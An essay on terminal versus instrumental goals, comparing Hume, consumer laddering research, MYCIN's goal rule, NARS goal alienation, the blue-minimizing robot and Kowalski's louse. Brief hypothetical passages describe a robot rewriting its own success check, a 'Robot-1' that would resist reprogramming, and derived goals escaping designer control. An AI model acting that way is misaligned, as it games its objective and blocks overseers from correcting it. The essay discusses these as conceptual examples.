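# Terminal Goals, Drives and Endorsed Values: How a Machine's Assigned Goal Differs from Human Motivation

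## What a terminal goal is, and what it means to endorse one

A terminal goal, or final goal, is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that the agent pursues because it serves another goal. The distinction is old in moral philosophy, and people who work on artificial intelligence use it to describe what a program is ultimately built to bring about.

Programs and people get their terminal goals differently. A programmer can write the top goal of a rule-based system (a program that acts by applying stored if-then rules) as a line of text, which the program can print on request. This is an assigned goal, meaning that a designer or user put it there from outside. A person's terminal goal may instead be an innate drive such as hunger, a motive the person could not name if asked, or a value the person has thought over and accepted. It is far from obvious whether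 "terminal goal" means the same thing in all of these cases, and people arguing about machines often apply conclusions from one case to another.

### Where the "why?" questions stop

The simplest way to look for a terminal goal is to keep asking why someone wants something. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health, because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man can give no further reason for hating pain, because he does not avoid it for the sake of anything else. The man might instead have said that he needs his health to work, works for money and wants money for pleasure, and he could give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume argues that a chain of reasons cannot go on for ever: "Something must be desirable on its own account". Different chains can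 have different endpoints, and here one ends in avoiding pain and the other in pleasure.

Hume does not discuss in that passage whether the reasons could instead run in a circle, with a man wanting health so he can work, work so he can earn money, and money so he can pay the doctor. But his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) suggests a reply. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he observes that learning that one thing causes another cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both. A man who cared about nothing in the circle would therefore have no reason to pursue anything in it.

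A more exact version of the distinction comes from decision theory. The LessWrong essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* sets out a decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a function P that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

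and the system picks the action for which this is highest. In the essay's example a sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the system gives her the penicillin. Now suppose it learns that she is allergic and that the injection would cut her chances to 0.1. The expected utility of injecting falls to 0.1, the system withholds the drug, and U has not moved at all. The terminal value is in U. The value of penicillin was only ever a consequence of U and P together. Strictly, the bare formula has no instrumental goals in it, since actions lead straight to outcomes. They come back once the system represents intermediate steps (keys to open the car, the car to reach the shop), and then only as a shortcut in planning.

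People do not keep their wants in two separate functions. According to the same essay, "We can't print out our complete network of values derived from other values", and finding out which are terminal is slow and error-prone. Market researchers have tried something close to Hume's exercise on real customers. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes interviews in which the interviewer gets a customer to name a difference between products and then repeatedly asks some version of "Why is that important to you?" One woman in a study of salty snacks began with flavoured chips. She said that their strong taste made her eat less, which kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure. Her final answer was self-esteem.

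Respondents often have no ready answer, so the interviewer asks what would happen if the thing were missing, or describes a concrete situation. The respondent then typically gives a reason. Reynolds and Gutman at one point rightly put the word "discovered" in inverted commas. If a reason appears only after several prompts from an interviewer trained to look for a personal value at the top, we can't tell from the interview whether the respondent had it all along or just invented it. The interview ends at self-esteem because the method treats values as the last rung, so it doesn't show that self-esteem is terminal for this woman.

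*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports a test of how many of their own objectives people leave out. MBA students who had recently chosen a business school were asked to imagine making that choice and write down every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these they had already written down. Across the 62 usable answers, the average student had written down 6.0 of the relevant objectives unaided and recognised another 7.6 only on seeing the list. When the students ranked the objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

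This is only indirect evidence about the end of the chain. Bond and colleagues did not try to separate means from ends, because one student may want to learn more in order to earn more, while another wants to learn for its own sake. A printed list can also give people new objectives as well as remind them of ones they already had. And people can come up with at least some of the objectives they fail to report. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people list more objectives, of no worse quality, when they are given category names to work from, or when they are challenged to do better and warned that important ones are missing.

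### Drives, desires about desires, and endorsed values

A drive is an innate mechanism that makes some states attractive or aversive without reasoning. Hunger is the standard example. Instinct is an older, similar notion. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James reports its usual definition as acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends" and without having learned how. One of his examples is a bird that presses oil from a gland and spreads it on her feathers. An instinct of this kind supplies the whole behavior, whereas a drive need only supply the motivation. For example, a hungry person who has never seen a vending machine can work out how to use one.

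A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a man who craves a drug may also want not to crave it. A reflectively endorsed value is one that its holder has considered and accepts as their own. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard give different accounts of what it means to accept a value in this way.

Neither the strength of a desire nor its origin determines whether a person endorses it. An addict may give in to a craving every time, and it may still be the first thing he would remove from himself if he could. Love for one's children is presumably about as innate as hunger, and most parents who thought about it would keep it. So "terminal" and "endorsed" are different properties. An addict may want the drug for its own sake, which makes the desire terminal, and still reject that desire completely. The top line of a rule-based program is terminal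 for that program, but the program has no attitude toward it unless somebody writes one in.

### Hume's argument that a passion cannot be false

The best-known argument that reason does not choose ends is in Hume's *Treatise*. Hume argues against the view, which he finds in most moral philosophy, that reason ought to govern the passions, his word for emotions and desires of every sort.

Hume argues that reason either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds causes and effects. Arithmetic by itself moves nobody. A merchant adds up what he owes a man because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Causal reasoning changes what people do only by extending a concern they already have. The prospect of pain from something makes them averse to it, and reason extends that aversion to whatever leads to it. Since only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, and reason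 cannot produce an impulse, reason cannot resist one either. Hume therefore concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

The important step for terminal goals is Hume's claim that a passion cannot conflict with the truth, because it has no "representative quality". Something can be false only if it represents something else and gets it wrong, as a belief can. A man's anger is a state he is in, and it no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does.

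Hume allows that a desire can be called unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or when the person has chosen means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in a belief. If someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, the longing stops when he learns that it isn't. Where there is no such mistake, reason has nothing to correct, so Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

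The comparison with height looks too strong, because anger is normally anger at someone, and a desire for a pear is about a pear. But the argument does not depend on the comparison. A desire to eat a pear has content, but it is not a claim that anyone has eaten the pear, so it is not false if the pear is uneaten. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it.

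Another objection is to the conclusion itself. Adrian Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, points to final ends that seem irrational in themselves, whatever the person believes. Examples are John Rawls's man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, and Howard Hughes in his last years, drugged and watching old films in a sealed, dirty room. Most readers will share Piper's reaction, but it is less clear what they are reacting to, and Piper grants that this sense of "irrational" is so far unexplained. A defender of Hume can agree that these lives are sad or alarming and still ask which rule of reasoning the grass-counter has broken.

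Hume argues that reason often seems to overrule desire because people mistake calm desires for reason. His examples are benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good. People make this mistake because these desires cause little disturbance in the mind and are known more by their effects than by how they feel.

### Justifying a goal and changing it

People often attribute to Hume both the claim that reason cannot justify a terminal goal or show it to be mistaken, and the claim that reasoning cannot cause a terminal goal to change. His argument that passions do not represent anything, and so cannot be true or false, supports only the first claim. Even if he is right about that, reasoning could still cause a terminal goal to change.

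A student might learn chemistry for the salary and, after ten years, do it for its own sake. The change took a great deal of reasoning and would not have happened without it, yet no step in that reasoning proved that chemistry is worth doing for itself. So thinking can cause a desire without justifying it. Hume's text makes it easy to confuse causing a desire with justifying one, because he argues in the same few pages that reason cannot move the will and that it can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion free of mistakes.

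In a machine, the two claims have little to do with each other, as the decision system with the penicillin shows. Calculation will never change the system's terminal goal, because its builder included no step that writes to U. A programmer could add a step that rewrites U whenever some calculation comes out a certain way, but the new goal would be no better justified than the old one.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any terminal goal. It is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or whether an agent would keep its original goal.

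### What "unconscious" can mean

To call a motive unconscious may be to make any of three claims about a person.

- She is unaware of the want itself.
- She knows what she wants but not where the want came from or what it is for.
- She knows of the want but not that it affected a particular choice.

A manager may know that she likes people from her home town but not notice that this decided her choice between two applicants. Someone with a sweet tooth knows about the want and can often say when it decided a choice, but may have no idea why sugar appeals to human beings. The strongest claim, and the hardest to establish, is that a person can be unaware of the want itself. *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation in Humans and Other Mammals*, a 2024 review, offers a possible example. It uses a model in which sexual motivation begins unconsciously and becomes conscious only through bodily feedback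 or felt desire. According to the review, questionnaires therefore may not be able to measure the strength of that motivation. But the unconscious beginning is part of the model the review adopts, so it isn't independent evidence that such wants exist.

Unawareness also comes in degrees. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* sorts decisions and intentions into three groups: those a person can often call to mind, those someone has to reconstruct from clues, sometimes with professional help, and those only psychoanalysis can reach. The business students' forgotten objectives were evidently close to the first group, since a printed list was enough to remind the students of them.

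Research on memory distinguishes declarative content, which its holder can state in words or symbols, from non-declarative content, which shows only in behaviour or bodily response. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* gives the examples of a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs and their effects, which is declarative, and a sculptor's ability to carve stone, which is non-declarative. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* makes a similar distinction between declarative memory, which people can consult deliberately, and procedural memory, whose formation shows only as a change in what they do.

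The line between knowing facts and having a skill is less clear in practice. The most famous evidence for it comes from the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror, and he improved over three days although each day he had no memory of having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that his performance drew on facts as well as skill, because he received and used spoken instructions every time. Motivation is mixed in a similar way. "I am hungry" is a correct declarative report, but the mechanism that makes food attractive to the speaker is not stored as a sentence.

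### Four questions for any terminal goal

With these distinctions in hand, the same four questions apply to a program, an animal or a person.

1. Where is the goal held? It might be a stored line of text, a bodily mechanism, or a value the person can put into words. It might also exist only in the description that an observer gives of the behaviour.
2. Can its owner report it? A correct report counts as introspective access only if the owner did not work it out by watching its own behaviour, as a stranger could.
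3. Can reflection change it? This is the question about causes, and a yes does not mean that reflection has shown the goal to be right or wrong.
4. Who or what set it: a designer, a user, natural selection, upbringing, or the owner's own earlier choices?

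## MYCIN: a rule-based program with its top goal written down

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections. A doctor typed in answers to its questions about the patient. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) described its task as choosing drugs for bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. The group later added rules for meningitis. MYCIN is a very simple example of a program with a terminal goal, because its top goal is a numbered rule that anyone can read, and the program can show a user how a question it has just asked serves that goal.

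### From the goal rule to a question

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge was written as if-then rules. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, counts 200 in 1975, and by 1978 there were almost 500. A rule that draws a conclusion carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 for how strongly the conclusion follows. For example, one rule concludes with certainty 0.8 that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if it is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. If those three facts have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the program takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

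MYCIN's top rule is Rule 092, which Shortliffe calls the goal rule. Its premise has two conditions. The first is "There is an organism which requires therapy". The second is that the program has considered whether the patient might have other organisms that need treatment but have not appeared in any current culture (a sample grown in the laboratory). If both conditions hold, the program compiles a list of drugs that may work against the organisms and then has to "Determine the best therapy recommendations from the compiled list". Otherwise it reports that the patient needs no therapy.

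A consultation has only two steps. MYCIN creates a record for the patient and then tries to apply Rule 092 to it. The consultation ends when that attempt is finished. MYCIN asks questions along the way only because it needs more information to evaluate the rule's premise.

It gets that information by backward chaining. A program that chains backward starts from something it has to establish and looks for rules that could establish it. The conditions of those rules become new goals, and the program looks for rules that could settle these in turn, until it reaches facts that it already has or can ask for. (A program can also run its rules forward, by taking in the facts first and applying every rule whose conditions they meet.)

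Rule 092's condition about an organism requiring therapy refers to an item called TREATFOR, the organisms to treat. MYCIN keeps a list of the rules that can settle each such item, and the list for TREATFOR contains Rules 090 and 149. Rule 090 specifies that organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. The program has no organisms on record yet, so it asks the doctor whether there are any. It must then determine whether each one is significant, and five rules are relevant to this. One of them, Rule 038, specifies that an organism from a normally sterile site in the body is probably significant. To use this rule, MYCIN needs the site the culture came from, which it has no rule for inferring, so it asks the doctor.

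The doctor sees only a question about where a sample came from, but the question serves a chain of four goals: to recommend a treatment, to find the organisms that need treating, to decide whether this organism is significant, and to identify the sample's site.

Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, do this work. MONITOR goes through the conditions of a rule in order. Whenever it lacks a fact, it calls FINDOUT, which can call MONITOR again to try more rules. FINDOUT asks the doctor for laboratory results first, and tries rules if the doctor doesn't have them. For facts a clinician would have to infer, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries the rules first and asks only if they don't give an answer. If one condition of a rule fails, MONITOR drops the rule without checking its remaining conditions, so the questions vary from patient to patient.

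### Asking the program WHY

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, at first in the programming language LISP and later in English. Randall Davis then replaced it with WHY, which moves up the chain of goals, and added HOW, which moves down. Both commands rely on a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. It contains every goal in the consultation and what the program did to achieve it, whether by asking the user or trying rules.

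In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three established facts: the organism is gram-negative, it is a rod, and it can grow with or without oxygen. It then displays the rest of Rule 037, which states that if the infection was caught outside hospital, such an organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and the program responds that the category is needed to identify the organism, citing Rule 003.

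The doctor now uses HOW to go down the tree, where the explanations end in something the doctor typed. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

The chain of goals ends at Rule 092 when followed upward. *Explanation* (1980), a draft book chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program that produced these explanations, shows a user typing WHY three times. The original question is whether the laboratory found a significant number of organisms. The program needs the answer to decide whether there is disease worth treating. It needs that decision to locate the infection, and it needs the location to work out which organisms the treatment should cover. The printed exchange stops there, but Clancey's diagram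 of the goals in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* places that last goal directly under Rule 092. The only item above the rule is REGIMEN, which he labels the main goal. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* confirms that a user could reach the topmost goal by repeating WHY.

If the doctor typed WHY once more, the program would find no further goal, whatever words appeared on the screen. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, explains that MYCIN takes WHY to mean "How is this information useful?" It looks for the rule in which the current goal appears, and then for the goal that this rule serves. REGIMEN is the root of the tree, with no goal above it. The man whom Hume questioned about his exercise also ran out of reasons, but he stopped where he did because he hated pain, while MYCIN stops at REGIMEN because there are no more links to follow.

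Within those limits, MYCIN's reports about its goals are better than most that people give. The woman who traced her taste in chips up to self-esteem may have thought of the reason during the interview, whereas MYCIN writes its record while it runs, and the rule it cites is the one that led to the question. *Explanation* puts accuracy first among its design aims, and admits a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's workings were unimpressive. The program reads its goals from its own store, while a stranger watching the screen sees only questions and could not infer the goals from them with any confidence. This is a reason to count the reports as introspective access, although a record of what the program did could be considered a kind of self-observation.

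There are exceptions. *Explanation* mentions that the first eight or nine questions of a consultation come from a start-up phase with its own mechanisms, and that a user who asks about them may get confusing answers. William Clancey found a larger gap when he tried to use MYCIN for teaching.

### What the rules leave out

One of MYCIN's rules bars it from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls puzzling over this rule soon after he joined the project in 1975. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

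The reason for the rule is that tetracycline binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out that none of this is in the program. MYCIN can cite and apply the rule, but it has no explanation of what the rule is for. A doctor who knows the reason can see when to break the rule in an unusual case, since discoloured teeth are better than death from an infection that tetracycline would cure. MYCIN can't weigh these harms because it has no information about teeth.

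Physicians weren't much better than MYCIN at explaining their rules. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or came up with reasons slowly and tentatively. Still, a doctor who doesn't know why tetracycline is bad for children can find out and then act differently in the next hard case, whereas MYCIN could do this only if somebody rewrote it.

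Clancey also observes that one could explain the tetracycline rule all the way down to the theory of chemical bonds, but that listeners are satisfied much sooner. Nobody feels a need to ask why people don't want black teeth. This is Hume's stopping point again, something people dislike for itself. MYCIN represents that dislike only as a ban on one drug for patients below a certain age.

So Rule 092 contains only part of what the designers were trying to bring about. Other parts are in prohibitions like the one on tetracycline and in the certainty factors. According to Clancey, the certainty factors in rules that link causes to diseases generally combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. In the penicillin example, one could read the system's values from its utility function, U. In MYCIN, a high number may mean that a disease is likely or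 that missing it would be terrible, and the program cannot show a user which.

A user could read in Rule 092 that MYCIN was looking for the "best" treatment, but the explanation commands could not originally show what made one treatment better than another. They worked only on rules, and the procedure that picked the best drugs was written in LISP code. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how Clancey became interested in moving the procedure into rules so that the program could explain it.

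Clancey's other main criticism is that the program's strategy is hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 535, for example, requires that the infection is meningitis, that there is only circumstantial evidence, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN tests conditions in the order listed and makes each unsettled one a goal, so the order determines what it investigates first. Meningitis comes before bacterial meningitis, so the program works from the general diagnosis to the specific one, as a sensible doctor might. It also checks the patient's age before asking about alcoholism, which keeps it from asking that question about a small child.

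The people who wrote the rules chose these orders for good reasons but didn't record the reasons. WHY will show that a question serves Rule 535, but not why it comes before another question. Sometimes there is no reason, because when several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them in numerical order, which is just the order in which people entered them. A user can't tell from the explanations whether the order of two questions reflects medical judgement or only the order in which the rules were entered.

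Rule 092 has the same defect. Clancey calls it more a procedure than a logical conjunction, because the program has to deal with the organisms before it can choose drugs for them. He describes REGIMEN as merely a placeholder, like the name of a subroutine. The top goal is therefore little more than a series of steps, which ends when the program recommends treatment or states that the patient needs none. It includes no condition about the patient recovering, though the designers presumably cared about that more than about anything else in the program.

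Clancey and a colleague wrote some of this down when they reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. They put its strategy in separate, general rules, such as one for pursuing the unusual causes of a disease. Untangling the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, which suggests that the missing reasons had been in those people's heads. By 1993 Clancey had come to think that a justification should explain how an earlier version of a rule had fallen short in use, rather than prove objectively that the rule is correct. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought he should have called them the team's representations of what certain doctors know.

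MYCIN can't change its top goal by reasoning about it. Its medical rules draw conclusions about patients, cultures, organisms and drugs. Davis added some meta-rules that can change the order in which other rules run, but only a programmer can replace Rule 092. The designers supplied the goal and any justification for it.

### Two claims about where a machine's goal is

In 2015 participants in an internet forum argued about what makes a machine's goal terminal, and MYCIN is a good test of their claims. One side said the matter is simple for a machine, because it represents its goals explicitly in a formal language. A goal is instrumental if it has a link to a higher goal and terminal if it doesn't, so a programmer can create a terminal goal by leaving out the link. The same side doubted that people have any terminal goals. On this view, people's goals either support one another in circles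 and tangles or are not really goals, and we would do better to describe people by their behaviour.

MYCIN fits the part about machines well, since anyone can read the rules and check that REGIMEN has no goal above it. But at one point the same side described a terminal goal as one that makes no reference to other goals. By that standard MYCIN has no terminal goal at its top, because Rule 092 refers to the organisms that need treatment. REGIMEN is terminal because no link leads from it to a higher goal. The links end there only within MYCIN, since for the Stanford researchers, getting a program to recommend drugs was a means to something else.

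The claim is too broad for machines in general, because a program can follow rules without storing any goal. The doubt about whether people have terminal goals is harder to assess. MYCIN's goals are easy to sort because the program has a complete record of what each one serves, but nobody has such a record for a person. If an interviewer keeps asking why and reaches no clear final goal, the person may have no terminal goal, or the interview may have missed it.

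The other side of the argument held that a machine's real terminal goal is the output of whatever part of it checks for success. In their example, a robot shoots blue objects with a laser, but only as a means of getting the check to return "true". If the robot could understand and alter its own workings, changing the check might be easier than continuing to shoot. They suspected that people are similar, and that their terminal goal would be to make the brain's reward centre fire.

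No part of MYCIN checks whether the recommendation was good or whether the patient got better. MONITOR checks whether a rule's conditions are true, but the program does nothing to make them true. If no organism requires treatment, MYCIN reports that and stops, and the consultation is just as complete as one that ends in a prescription. The nearest thing to a success signal is the mark that FINDOUT leaves on an item after investigating it. The mark keeps the program from repeating work, and the program doesn't choose its questions to get more marks.

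The claim is also wrong about machines that do rate their results. The penicillin system uses U to compare outcomes, but "U returns 1" is not one of the outcomes on its list. A programmer could build a system that treats the reading of its own success check as an outcome and can affect the check. The worry about the blue-shooting robot would then be justified. But a machine doesn't have these additional features just because it contains a check.

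### Derived goals that outlive their purpose

In MYCIN, a subgoal lasts only as long as it is needed. When a rule needs the site of the culture, FINDOUT determines it and returns the answer to that rule, which ends the subgoal. Finding culture sites never becomes a goal in itself.

NARS, a reasoning system designed on the assumption that it will always be short of knowledge and computing resources, works differently. *The self-organization of goals* distinguishes its original goals, which come from outside, from its derivative goals, which it produces itself. If NARS has goal A and believes that achieving B would help achieve A, it can derive B as a goal. It doesn't pursue B immediately, because B might interfere with something more important. Deriving B first changes its "desire-value", a measure of how desirable B is given all the goals the system has considered, and NARS actively pursues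 B only if that value is high enough.

After that, NARS processes B independently, like any other goal, and doesn't keep the link to A permanently. It may still pursue B after achieving or dropping A, or even when B has begun to obstruct A. *The self-organization of goals* calls this goal alienation and relates it to Allport's 1937 notion of "functional autonomy". The paper treats the innate drives of humans and animals as their original goals and all their other motivations as derived. It argues that people now play games and listen to music for fun, whatever purpose these activities once served. The student who came to do chemistry for its own sake would be another example.

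One reason to build a system this way is that tracking where every goal came from takes memory and time. Another is that a derived goal may become useful again after its parent is gone. The chapter makes the stronger claim that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. It rejects the alternative of deriving only goals that the system can prove consistent with the original ones, arguing that such a system would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer.

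That conclusion seems too strong. As the chapter says, a system with limited knowledge will surely sometimes be wrong about whether B leads to A. But a system that remembered why it was pursuing B could drop B when it discovered the mistake, and remembering a reason doesn't require a proof. The argument from limited resources shows that forgetting some links does little harm and is often sensible, but not that a system has to forget the links that matter most.

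MYCIN can answer WHY because its history tree keeps every link for the length of a consultation. Once NARS has lost the link between B and A, it can no longer explain why it adopted B. By the forum's test, B would now count as a terminal goal because it has no link to a higher one, even though no designer assigned it and the system never decided to value it for itself. *The self-organization of goals* therefore warns designers that choosing benign original goals is not enough to control such a system, because the goals it ends up with also depend on its beliefs, which it gets from experience.

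## The blue-minimizing robot: rules with no goal inside

NARS can forget why it adopted a goal, but it still stores the goal. Some rule-based programs never store a goal at all, though anyone watching them would say they had one. The best-known example is the imaginary robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), which has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its whole program is one loop. The robot moves forward a certain distance, sweeps its camera around and measures how blue the picture is. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops and fires the laser at the blue area before moving on.

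Alexander suggests that the robot might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells dyed blue, or a weapon that the Department of Homeland Security uses against terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, observers would be tempted to call it a blue-minimizer, a machine whose goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Alexander then changes the robot's circumstances until that description predicts the wrong behaviour.

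### Holograms and lenses

Suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. The robot shoots at the hologram instead, because its camera detects no blue on the projector. The shot has no effect, and the robot fires again every time it comes back.

Suppose someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow objects look blue. A machine with the goal of minimizing blue would have a reason to stop this person, or to correct for the lens afterwards. The robot's program contains nothing about lenses, so it does neither and starts shooting yellow objects.

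Alexander also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that cannot read the program. Without introspective access, the module can only infer a goal from the robot's behaviour, as a stranger would, so it might wrongly conclude, like everyone else, that it is on a quest against blue. Even if the module were taught how projectors work, the robot would go on firing at the hologram. With the lens on, the module would know that the robot was shooting yellow objects, and might be ashamed of having abandoned the quest.

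Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could still describe it as having a more complicated goal, which is to minimize whatever its present camera registers as blue, except for holograms, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. Homeland Security may have wanted to kill terrorists, but that goal was never in the robot's code.

### A louse and its designer

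The logician Robert Kowalski shows in more detail how a designer can turn a goal into rules that don't contain it. Kowalski (2010), in *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, starts with an imaginary wood louse that has three rules:

- If it's clear ahead, move forward.
- If there's an obstacle ahead, turn right.
- If tired, stop.

This louse never eats, so it will die. Kowalski therefore has its designer start again from two top-level goals for the louse, to stay alive as long as possible and to have as many children as possible. The louse isn't intelligent enough to reason about these goals, so the designer does the reasoning in advance.

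She believes that the louse will stay alive if it looks for food when hungry, eats the food it finds, rests when tired and defends itself when threatened. "Looks for food" is still too abstract for a louse. But she also believes that it can look for something by moving forward when the way is clear, turning right at any obstacle that isn't the thing it needs, and stopping when it reaches the thing. She puts these movements in place of "looks for food", and running away in place of "defends itself", which gives her five rules:

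- If hungry and it's clear ahead, move forward.
- If hungry and there's an obstacle ahead that isn't food, turn right.
- If hungry and there's food ahead, stop and eat it.
- If tired, rest.
- If threatened with attack, run away.

Three more rules, for finding a mate, follow the same pattern as the ones for finding food. In one, the louse stops and tries to make babies when a mate is ahead. But none of the eight rules contains either of the top-level goals, which are to stay alive as long as possible and to have as many children as possible.

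The rules can conflict, so the designer adds conditions that put escape first and rest last. In her final version, the louse rests only if it is not hungry, is not threatened and does not want a mate. So a hungry louse that never finds food will keep walking however tired it gets, even if resting would keep it alive longer. As with the robot and the hologram, someone who knew only the goal would predict the wrong behaviour.

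An observer who knows what food, rest and predators do to an animal could still work backwards from the rules and guess that they help to keep the louse alive. Kowalski compares this to decompiling, in which a programmer recovers a high-level program from low-level code, and he warns that it isn't always possible. The observer has to supply the facts about food and predators because the rules don't include them. The louse doesn't have those facts or any way to reason about them. It can only match what it senses against the conditions of its rules.

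Even a good observer might not be able to tell which goal was terminal. Kowalski points out that staying alive may be just a subgoal of having children, and having children just a way to promote the survival of the louse's genes. A designer who cared about survival for its own sake could write the same rules as one who cared only about genes. The same goals can also lead to different rules. In *The Meaning of Life*, an earlier version of the chapter, the designer has a different belief about self-defence, so the threatened louse attacks pre-emptively instead of running away.

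Kowalski borrows a less fanciful example from Herbert Simon, a set of four rules for solving equations such as 7X + 6 = 4X + 12. One rule removes any X term from the right-hand side, another removes any number from the left, and a third divides by the number in front of X. The fourth stops and checks the answer once the equation has the form X = N. The rules produce 3X + 6 = 12, then 3X = 6, then X = 2. Nothing in them represents the goal of solving the equation. If a programmer added MYCIN's WHY command to this program, it would have no goal to print.

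### Thermostats and hackers

In the replies to Alexander's post, Richard Kennaway objected that describing the robot's program doesn't show that it has no goal, any more than pointing out that it's made of atoms would. For Kennaway, a goal is a variable that a control system holds steady. The robot's variable is the number of blue objects, the target is zero, and the robot fires whenever the number is above zero. If it met blue objects that a laser couldn't damage, it would be a failing control system. On this view, the robot has a goal even though it isn't aware of it.

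Kennaway's clearer example is a thermostat. On its own, it only opens or closes a switch when its sensor passes a certain temperature, but in a room it keeps the temperature constant. A candle near the sensor makes the rest of the room colder, which is baffling unless one knows that the thermostat is holding the temperature steady at the sensor.

Alexander replied that the robot's program has no variable corresponding to the number of blue objects. He contrasted it with "Robot-1", which does have the goal of killing terrorists. Robot-1 would do anything it could to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot would let anyone reprogram it. Alexander argued that its goal could not be to see less blue either, since it would then shoot its own camera once and stay still. He conceded that the robot has goals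 by Kennaway's definition, and restated his claim to say that those goals are not "context-independent and reflective".

Alexander is right about the missing variable. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but the robot doesn't count blue objects, and after firing it moves on without checking whether the blue has gone. But resisting a hacker is too strict a test for having a goal. MYCIN's top goal is written in Rule 092, yet MYCIN would do nothing to stop a programmer from deleting it. To resist, Robot-1 needs both a goal and the ability to predict what the hacker's changes would lead to.

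In another reply, Wei Dai imagined a robot that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. Its utility function counts blue cells as bad. Dai was asking what such a robot could really want, given that the world isn't a grid, but his example also complicates the hologram case. His robot has a stored goal, and it would still keep firing at the hologram because it wrongly predicts that firing will work. So the pointless shooting doesn't by itself show that a machine has no goal, since the machine might have a goal and a false belief. We know that Alexander's robot has no stored goal only because he tells us the whole program.

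### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to attribute goals to a thing without examining its inner workings. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the physical interactions of its parts. The design stance uses what its designer meant it to do. *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (John McCarthy, 1990) describes Dennett's example of a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock and wakes to it without thinking about its mechanism. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well really is a believer. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, he sometimes applies it even to a thermostat.

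This can seem to make goals depend on who is watching. A commenter on Alexander's post imagined blue aliens that thrive on laser energy and would take the robot for an automatic baby feeder. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* discusses a similar objection about Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics, and so never need to treat people as having beliefs. Its answer is that the Martians would miss something objective, because human behaviour has patterns that one can describe only from the intentional stance.

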